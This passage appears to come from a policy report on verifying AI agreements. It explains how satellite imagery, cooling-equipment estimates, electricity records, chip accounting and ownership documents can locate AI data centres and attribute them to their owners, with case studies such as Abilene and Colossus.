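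The next step is to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that the group often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good guide to it. The cooling equipment has to be able to remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power.

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

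IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling capacity is somewhat higher than IT power because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. The cooling overhead accounts for this difference. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. The group assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

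If the researchers know which chips are on the site and how many, they can calculate the power from those instead:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The overhead of 1.14 here allows for equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI considers this calculation more reliable than the one based on cooling, but the chip count is harder to obtain. Where both calculations are possible, their results can be checked against each other.

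#### Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model used these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit gave the researchers something to compare this with. It lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, each 3 gallons a minute counts as one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

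144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit does not record a measurement of heat. The convention assumes that the water cools by about 10 °F (5.6 °C) as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would remove 254 MW. The comparison shows that the model can reproduce a tower's nominal rating from a photograph of its fans.

Neither figure is the building's IT power. If the cooling overhead were 1.1 (a value chosen here for illustration), 210.5 MW of cooling would support about 191 MW of IT power. With that IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2, total facility power would be about 230 MW.

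#### Abilene

Researchers have more kinds of evidence about the Stargate campus at Abilene. Epoch AI compared six sources for its power, some of them direct reports and others estimates based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW of IT power per building.

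The highest of the six figures is 37% above the lowest. Across eight such buildings, the difference would be about 400 MW, as much as a large data centre uses. The researchers chose 147 MW by judging which sources deserve the most weight, and another group could reasonably have chosen a higher figure.

#### How large the errors are

A cooling unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Product specifications suggest the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice Epoch AI's estimate, or as little as half. The errors found so far are smaller. The group's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

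Those percentages probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the adjustment. Further analysis by the group suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate were 100 MW, there would be an 80% chance that the true value was between 71 and 140 MW. That would be strong evidence against a declaration of 20 MW, but it could not show that a declaration of 90 MW was false.

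Converting power to computing capacity adds another source of error. At the ratios for New Carlisle and Abilene, about 790 and 1,240 H100e per megawatt, a site with 71 to 140 MW could have from 56,000 to 174,000 H100e. To narrow this range, Epoch AI uses records of which companies bought which chips, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For a Google data centre that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. This step does not use the images, and a mistake about who owns the chips would carry over into the estimate.

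#### The mistake at Fairwater

The method also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first analysed the Fairwater data centre, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water carries away a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can support a far larger power load than a unit with a similar fan that only blows air.

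The researchers recognised the figure as unrealistic because the building was too small for it. A mistake that turned 150 MW into 250 MW might have looked plausible and stayed in the database. Equipment is hardest to identify correctly where the designs are unfamiliar, which could be a problem in countries whose data centres analysts have studied less.

### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists study compared satellite images of two large sites with public claims about them. Its author helped label images for Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, but this connection does not affect its comparisons with company statements.

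#### Ajman

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The company said on 15 October that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth that later became a road.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists study compares this claim with an image from 3 April, in which parts of the foundations are still missing. That image casts some doubt on the claim, but the builders could have made a lot of progress in the 18 days before the announcement. Later images are stronger evidence against it. In late May and June, workers were still covering the foundations with what looks like concrete. On 22 August, four months after the announcement, the metal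 frame was only nearing completion and some of the foundation at the eastern end was still bare.

According to the study, Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The company's timetable also slipped. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said the first phase would end in December 2026. A register based on the first announcement would have listed the data centre as operating while it was still being built.

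#### Colossus

The other site was xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 AI chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Pictures from 31 March 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12.

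The pictures that exposed the 35 turbines were taken from an aeroplane on a flight arranged for the purpose. Aircraft can take much more detailed pictures than satellites, and from an angle that shows the sides of equipment. But aircraft need access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a government with something to hide can refuse it. The October count is better evidence of what a monitor could do from space, though it could not show how many of the turbines were running.

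Colossus also shows how much more useful satellite images are when combined with other records. The images showed three substations on the site. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and another was about the same size, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's plans confirmed this. Without the published figure for the first substation, the images would have given only a rough idea of the second's capacity.

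Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was less precise. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the estimated capacity ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence for the figure.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they reasoned that it is difficult to determine from an image the number of chips, their type and the power they use, which are the things a monitor most wants to know.

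According to the study, satellites cannot photograph chips inside a building, but their images can confirm visible equipment and construction progress, and can support broad estimates of capacity; pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show how the builders have laid out the floor for rows of racks, which would give some idea of how many racks the hall will hold.

Work since 2024 has weakened Heim and Pilz's objection about power. Epoch AI's estimates are usually close enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one, but they are estimates of capacity, and a half-empty data centre can have all its cooling equipment in place. The objection about chips is still strong. The chip types in Epoch AI's database come mainly from sales records and company statements, and an owner could replace every chip in a building without changing anything visible from above.

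Heim and Pilz consider ordinary satellite images much better for tracking construction than for following a finished site, where the only visible changes may be cars in the car park. They also doubt that an analyst could reliably find even a very large data centre without already knowing roughly where to look. That is a serious weakness for their purpose, which was to study the spread of computing power as a whole. It matters less to an inspector who has a declaration with coordinates and wants to know whether the site matches.

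### Missing, old and altered images

Cloud is the most common obstacle to satellite imaging. Suppose a satellite passes over a site every five days and cloud hides the site 70% of the time. If cloud cover is independent from one pass to the next, the chance of getting no clear image in a month of six passes is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The real chance would be higher in a rainy season, because cloudy days tend to cluster.

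An image may also be too old to be useful. Epoch AI's page on the Omaha site lists five high-resolution images since land clearing began in 2021, the latest from 13 May 2026. That may be enough for a site that changes slowly, but IT power at Abilene grew by 618 MW between March and December 2026, an average of nearly 70 MW a month. An analyst using a three-month-old image of the Abilene campus could have underestimated its IT power by about 200 MW.

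Satellite companies sometimes withhold images. During the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, commercial operators stopped selling images of the conflict region under pressure from the US government, according to The Space Review. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) names Planet Labs, an American company, among those that reportedly restricted access. A monitor that depended on these companies would have lost its view of every data centre in the area for reasons unrelated to AI.

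Buying from suppliers in several countries would reduce this risk. Villanueva also describes reports that a Chinese company, MizarVision, published images of American military equipment in the Middle East. American satellites are not always the best, either. In a 2021 comparison of commercial imaging satellites, a US intelligence agency ranked American systems first in only three of nine categories, according to the think tank CSIS (2024).

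Someone may also have altered an image before the monitor receives it. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a military facility near St Petersburg that copied squares of forest hid on the Russian service Yandex Maps. The repeated pattern looked odd, and images from other providers showed buildings and paved ground there. Strick warns that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with generative AI, would have been harder to spot from the image alone.

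Comparing images from only two providers may not be enough to reveal what is at a site. At a military area in Yongsan, Seoul, the South Korean service Naver showed copied forest and Google Earth showed a blur, but an archive from a third company, Esri, showed buildings and roads. Purchased images can also be false. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons store.

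A fake image can also accompany a claim that is partly true. In March 2026, the *Tehran Times* published "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. Strick recounts that the German broadcaster DW traced them to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "after" picture was made with AI. Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base. Similarly, showing that a picture of a data centre is fake would not settle whether the data centre exists.

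The safest course is to order new images directly from at least two satellite companies in different countries and compare them. The site record should give each image's supplier and the date the satellite took it, which may be months before an analyst looked at it.

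## How small can a facility be before it is missed?

An analyst with a site's coordinates only has to decide whether the building there matches its description. To find an unreported data centre, the analyst has to consider every building that might house one and rule out almost all of them. Baker and colleagues treat checking known data centres and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks, and a tool that is excellent for the first can be poor for the second.

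### Why most flagged buildings are false alarms

Suppose a country has a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are AI data centres. A program that sorts satellite images recognises all 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings.

False flags: 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

Share of flags that are right: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

About ten in eleven flags are wrong, even though the program never misses a data centre and correctly rules out 99% of ordinary buildings. If a monitor gave the same program a list of 1,000 declared data centres, 50 of which were something else, the program would confirm all 950 real ones and an average of 0.5 of the other 50. More than 99.9% of its confirmations would therefore be right. This share is much higher than in the national search because most buildings on the list are data centres, while almost none of the buildings in the country are.

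Inspectors could not check every building the national search flagged. Ten teams each visiting one building every working day would need more than four years to see all 10,990, and by then many of the sites would have changed. The program's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% for even half of the flags to be right.

A cheaper approach is to check the flagged buildings against another kind of evidence before sending anyone to inspect them. If electricity records let analysts keep 90% of the real data centres and only 1% of the other flagged buildings, the list would shrink to 900 data centres and about 100 other buildings. About nine in ten buildings on the list would then be data centres, but the analysts would have dropped 100 real ones.

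Combining images with electricity records works only if the two kinds of evidence fail on different buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent, which is probably too strong an assumption. A refrigerated warehouse has a lot of cooling equipment and draws power steadily through the night, so it could resemble a compute facility in both.

### Clymer's classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one public test of such a program, Joshua Clymer's image classifier from 2025. The classifier found every data centre in the sample except the four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

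That is weak evidence for a limit at 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to estimate well how often it would find a small site. A classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites the classifier found above 10 MW, or how often it flagged ordinary buildings. Without that second figure, nobody can redo the million-building calculation with real numbers.

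They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100e (about 10 MW) rests on a single analysis. One study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but it cannot rule out detecting smaller ones. A more thorough search might find them, and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed capabilities.

### What fades as a facility shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten compare methods of detecting facilities of four sizes. The table summarises their reasoning about satellite images and electricity records for a facility that nobody is trying to hide.

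| Size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Similar electricity customers | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Very large arrays | Few, such as large cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much less often |
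| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | No |

A facility with 10,000 H100e can fit in a building of about 2,000 m², but it must shed 10 MW of heat. The cooling towers used for this are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and a row of them beside such a small building is unusual.

Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1,000 H100e facility use air-cooled chillers, which also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Buildings with central chillers account for 19% of American commercial floor space. A 100 H100e facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

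The type of cooling equipment is a less reliable guide than this suggests. Abilene, with about a million H100e, uses air-cooled chillers. Counting the chillers helps. If each removes about 1 MW of heat, a 10 MW site needs at least ten, while a 1 MW site needs one or two and could be mistaken for a hotel. A search based on cooling might miss Amazon's standard buildings even at well above 10 MW, because they have no obvious fans outside.

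Pictures taken from aircraft would help an analyst tell one kind of chiller from another, though not learn what the chiller is cooling.

#### Electricity records

Utilities know how much power each customer uses and when. A data centre's load is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines have a load similar to a data centre's. The 137 mines in the official American count average 75 MW each, as much as an AI data centre with about 75,000 H100e.

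Smaller sites are also harder to single out because there are more ordinary data centres of similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A monitor that lowered its search limit from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would therefore have roughly 20 to 30 times as many known data centres to rule out, in addition to any other kinds of building it checked.

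A national regulator can order utilities in its own country to hand over their records. A foreign monitor needs the host country's cooperation, so these records are hardest to get from the countries it suspects most.

Energy readings are more useful at a known site. If a company declares a 5 MW data centre and the meter shows a steady 12 MW, the monitor can ask about that specific discrepancy. Wasil and colleagues suggest that accurate energy readings could also give a reasonable estimate of how many operations a facility has carried out. The monitor would need to know which chips were inside, since newer chips do more operations with the same energy.

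#### Better chips raise the limit

The smallest site that satellites can find depends on heat, so it is roughly fixed in megawatts, but the computing capacity of a site that size keeps growing as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If a 10 MW site holds 10,000 H100e now, a 10 MW site built with new chips would be no easier to see but would hold 16,000 after a year and about 41,000 after three.

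#### Which missed facilities matter

Whether a missed facility is dangerous depends partly on what an agreement prohibits. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the total operations in one training run. The cap is 10²⁴ in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two.

At half of its peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100e would take 12 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and a little over three years to reach 10²⁷. A single site that could exceed the highest ceiling within a year would probably be large enough for satellites to see, so they could help a great deal in enforcing that ceiling. A site with 1,000 H100e could exceed the lowest ceiling in 12 days, and satellites might well miss a site that small, so they could not enforce that ceiling.

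These times are for one site working alone. Several small facilities that shared a training run could reach a ceiling sooner, and a monitor might miss every one.

### How much researchers have located

Epoch AI's database shows how much a public search can find. In November 2025 the group estimated that the database covered 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, so the share outside the database could be anywhere from 21 to 70%.

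Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest sites. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 MW, so the database's gaps are probably due more to a shortage of leads and researchers' time than to the quality of satellite images.

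Even large companies' sites can go unnoticed for a while. When Epoch AI was looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. A monitor that finds an unlisted data centre should therefore not assume that the owner tried to hide it.

### Counting chips

Comparing chip production with the chips accounted for can also give a rough upper limit on hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten make this comparison with 2025 data from Epoch AI.

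| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Total produced | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 million |

About 4.5 million chips are not attributed to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million, which is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Those million chips could also be split among ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000, so the bound is more useful for limiting the total number of hidden chips than the number of sites.

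It also depends on trusting the known owners, because a chip with a known owner may still be in an unknown place. At the time of these figures, Epoch AI had identified facilities that held 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but were not at any site in the database. Most were probably in ordinary cloud data centres, but the count alone cannot confirm that.

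If the production figure were even 1% too low, the count would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for two very large data centres.

Sales records are weakest where chips pass through several intermediaries. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research organisation, notes that US rules already require exporters to trace chips to their end users, but that gaps in enforcement remain. C4ADS wants stronger checks on resellers.

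The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it proposes that the United States and China jointly control AI chips, and estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of those are in giant data centres, and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

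The group's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A reader's comment under the post quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, about one and a half times the capacity of Abilene, so a small percentage can still amount to a very large data centre if the world total is large enough.

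Accounting for chips would be easier if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards. No new chips could then reach hidden sites, so the monitor would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for existing hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds fall.

### Documents and whistleblowers

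Documents can reveal facilities that are too small to stand out from above. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, that would together use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. That averages about 3,000 chips per site, which would draw 3 to 4 MW, close to the size of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

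The investigation established what the developers planned to install, but plans are weaker evidence than a finished building. A monitor would still need to find out whether the chips had arrived.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal a site, even if its chips came through an untraceable seller.

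The people who build and run a facility may also report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes human sources as usable within a year, including whistleblowers and interviews by international officials. These sources could reveal a facility's location and also its purpose, which images and electricity records rarely show.

Small facilities are also harder to find through reports from people who know about them, because there are fewer such people. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is over 99% if 500 people know about it, but 18% if 20 people do. The real chances may be lower, since the owner of a secret facility would choose its staff carefully and the staff might all fear the same punishment.

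Better protection for whistleblowers would make reports more likely. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protections specifically for AI and technology workers, and cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections.

Even a vague tip can make a satellite search much more useful. Suppose a former electrician tells a monitor that there is a secret data centre in a county with 500 large buildings. The program with a 1% false-positive rate would flag the data centre and about five other buildings. Inspectors would have about six places to visit instead of 10,990. If the electrician was wrong, they would learn this after about five visits.

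### When someone is hiding the facility

Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They say researchers have studied concealment too little to put firm limits on what is possible. Baker and colleagues expect that even a monitor combining images, supplier records and inspections would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security.

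Using several methods still helps, because the owner has to evade all of them. If four independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site, together they would have an 87% chance. But an owner who is careful about one kind of evidence is likely to be careful about the others, so the true figure would be lower.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no facility exists, unless the search would probably have found one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret data centre. If its search had an 80% chance of finding a site of that size, an empty result should lower its suspicion to about 2%. If the search had a 20% chance, its suspicion should fall only to about 8%. The 80% figure might apply to a very large facility and the 20% figure to a small one, but nobody has measured either probability.

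How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections a ban on nuclear tests should allow. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each side's number reflected such a choice. The treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly exempt facilities too small to find reliably, but the exemption would have to cover more computing capacity each year as chips improved.

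## How does a monitor find out who owns and uses a facility?

After finding a data centre, a monitor still has to find out who controls it. Satellite images reveal little about this, so most of the evidence comes from permits, tax agreements, land records and company announcements, each of which usually covers only some of the parties. Mistakes about ownership can be serious. In 1998, the United States attacked the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan without knowing who owned it.

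### The layers of control

A large data centre may have a landowner, a developer and outside investors as well as an operator, a chip owner and a compute user. The table shows what each party controls and who fills each role at the original Stargate campus in Abilene.

| Party | What it controls | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The land, and sometimes the grid connection | Lancium |
| Developer | The design and construction of the buildings | Crusoe |
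| Investors | The money for construction, and often the finished buildings | Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, with Crusoe |
| Operator | Access to the buildings, power and cooling | Crusoe |
| Chip owner | Whether to keep, move or sell the chips | Oracle |
| Compute user | What the chips run | OpenAI |

Any of these companies may have a parent company, and each parent has a home government that can give it orders. That adds little at Abilene, where all the companies in the table are American. But a data centre in Malaysia could have a local landowner, an American operator and a Chinese customer, so three governments might claim some authority over it.

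The party a monitor needs to identify depends on the monitor's purpose. It needs to identify the operator to have a site switched off, and the compute user to find out who is training a prohibited model. The compute user may have no direct contract with the landowner or the developer.

### Stargate Abilene, from the land up

Lancium, an energy technology company, began working with the city of Abilene in 2021, when the city annexed more than 800 acres (about 320 hectares) of the company's land. In March 2025, the city's economic development agency described Lancium as the owner and master developer of the campus and said Lancium was leasing part of the land to Crusoe (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025).

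The investors were public by then. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) had announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings, which Crusoe would design, build and operate. The announcement identified the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", meaning one of the 100 largest American companies by revenue that also runs computing on a huge scale. Few companies fit that description, and the trade publication DatacenterDynamics noted that earlier reports had named Oracle. A monitor who assumed that the tenant was also the compute user would have wrongly ruled out OpenAI, which was not a Fortune 100 company.

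Even people close to a deal can describe it wrongly. In January 2025, Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, linked the site to Stargate in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), but called Stargate a "federal government initiative". Stargate is a private project. In September 2025, OpenAI described the planned $500 billion as its own commitment and said it had chosen new sites with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. A monitor that relied on the law firm's description would have recorded the US government as the party behind the site.

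Local documents still did not name the tenant that spring. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), published on 1 May, describes eight buildings and a $47 billion investment but names only Lancium and Crusoe. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), published the same month, does not name the tenant either.

It became clear that summer who owned the chips and who was using them. In July, OpenAI reported that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June, and that OpenAI was already using them to train and run models. The Development Corporation of Abilene, a city agency, named Oracle as the tenant in its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an award entry due by 29 August. The application also lists "Stargate 1" as another name for Project Radiance, so a monitor can match the city's records to OpenAI's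 announcements.

About nine months passed between the announcement of the joint venture and OpenAI's statement that it was using the site. A monitor that read only official local documents would have known the landowner and developer months before it could identify anyone who owned or used the chips.

Crusoe now has a second major customer in Abilene. In March 2026, Crusoe (2026) announced a separate 900 MW campus for Microsoft beside the existing buildings, with two data centre buildings and a power plant. Microsoft took on the project after OpenAI declined it, according to Fortune (2026). Crusoe expects the combined site to reach about 2.1 GW, so a register that treated the two campuses as one site with OpenAI as its only user would be wrong about roughly 43% of the planned capacity.

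### Which documents reveal which party

American developers have to deal with several public bodies before they can open a data centre, and each keeps different records.

| Document | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Land and company records | Who bought the land, and the buyer's registered address | The company that will use the site |
| Tax agreement | The property owner, planned investment and expected jobs | The chip owner and compute user |
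| Air-quality permit | The facility's owner, its generators or gas turbines, and sometimes its plans | The chip owner and compute user |
| Grid or utility filing | The size and timing of new electricity demand | Often the customer's name |
| Company statement | The tenant, the chips or the user, if the company chooses to disclose them | The terms of the contract |

A tax agreement may give only the name of a company that exists for that one project. In June 2026, Haskell County in Texas signed one with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a company registered in Delaware. "DC" presumably stands for data centre. The county's file name for the agreement includes "Crusoe", a lead that a monitor would still have to confirm.

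Developers have ordinary reasons to set up single-purpose companies. If one project fails, its creditors usually cannot claim the developer's other buildings, and a lender can secure its loan against a single site. But these companies make ownership harder to trace, especially if they are registered in Delaware, which does not publish the names of a limited liability company's owners. A monitor can check whether other developments share the company's registered address or managers, though a shared address is weak evidence if it belongs to an agent that represents thousands of companies.

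Building records can also omit the customer. Crusoe has filed plans with Texas regulators for two data centres in Jayton, at a combined cost of $4.8 billion. The filings give the size of each building and the construction schedule but not the customer, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*. They also don't show whether Crusoe will run the computers itself. The first building is due to open in May 2029, so Crusoe may not have a customer yet. A monitor should record the user as "unknown" and check again before the opening.

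Company statements fill some of these gaps. Epoch AI found the power capacity and number of chips at Abilene in Crusoe's 2024 report on its social and environmental impact. Contractors also publicise their work, and one has discussed its part in building Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana.

#### How much each customer rents

The hardest fact to find is how much of a site each customer uses. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement at a particular data centre is often secret. Even a perfect analysis of the buildings and equipment would not reveal each customer's share.

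Uncertainty about how companies share a site can matter more than errors in the estimate of its power. Suppose two AI companies share a data centre with 100,000 H100e, and a monitor knows only that each has at least a tenth of it. Either company could have anywhere from 10,000 to 90,000 H100e, a ninefold range. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, by contrast, are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

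If customers rented whole halls, such as the 32 in the eight original buildings at Abilene, a monitor could work out each customer's share from the electricity meter for each hall. But cloud companies can move customers between machines from one hour to the next. A monitor would then need the operator's billing records, and the shares might change within days.

### Code names and vague plans

Developers often give a project a code name while they buy land and seek approval. One example is Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, a planned campus of nine buildings totaling more than four million square feet (about 370,000 m²). The project was first publicly linked to Atlas Development, according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center*. Prologis, a large industrial property company, is now developing it. A search for Prologis in the earliest records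 could have missed the project, and neither company's name shows who will use the computers.

Code names can also change. In Wyoming, Crusoe and an energy company announced a 1.8 GW data centre as Project Jade. Google later revealed that it was behind the project and renamed it Project Tembo, according to ServerNews' *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД*. A register that listed both names without coordinates might count the same 1.8 GW twice.

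The wording of planning documents can also obscure what a facility is for. Early discussions about Project Sail included rezoning rural land for "light industrial" use. Other projects appear in local records as "data processing" or a "technology campus". Many local planning codes have no category for data centres, so such wording isn't always an attempt to hide anything. The village of Ashville, Ohio, used the phrase "data processing, hosting and related services" in its own temporary ban on data centres.

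A very large plot near high-voltage lines, with plans for a new substation and rows of backup generators, is much stronger evidence of a data centre than the project's name. Draft agreements between developers and local governments can also show a monitor the project's scale early, because they set out who will pay for new roads, water pipes and power lines. Environmental permits sometimes describe the facility openly. Those for "Project Louie" in Indiana describe a campus of six data centre buildings.

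#### Reasons for secrecy, and objections to it

The main commercial reason for secrecy is the price of land. A developer may need to buy neighbouring plots from many owners, and the last few could demand far more if they learned that the buyer was one of the world's richest companies. Customers have another reason to stay anonymous, because rivals could guess an AI company's plans from how much computing capacity it rents. The Development Corporation of Abilene also called its project sensitive and said it was increasingly relevant to national security.

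Critics object that residents cannot question or oppose a data centre they do not know is coming. Many of the people affected have no experience of such projects. Tom's Guide cites figures from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, showing that 67% of planned American data centres are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that do not yet have one.

The argument about land prices is reasonable only until the developer has bought the land, so it cannot justify keeping the compute user secret for years after a site opens. The concern about rivals lasts longer, but it is only a reason against publishing the customer's name. A company could still give the name to a regulator in confidence. The EU already keeps energy figures for individual data centres confidential in this way.

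### Data centres run by foreign companies

A government may have some power over a data centre abroad if one of its companies runs it. International law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its companies' conduct in other countries, and the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. A regulator could try to use the same principle to make an operator report on its customers.

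*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this might apply. Its registry, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, covers 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including planned sites, supercomputers and cloud services. Their total reported investment is $360 billion.

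To build the registry, the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries during the second and third quarters of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country and followed up unclear results with ordinary searches and trade databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project, including its investment value, use and operator. A program extracted more details from the source pages, and the researchers checked all the data by hand.

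| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operate 27%, accounting for 56% of the value. A government that builds a data centre at home to gain control over its computing may therefore still depend on a foreign company to run it.

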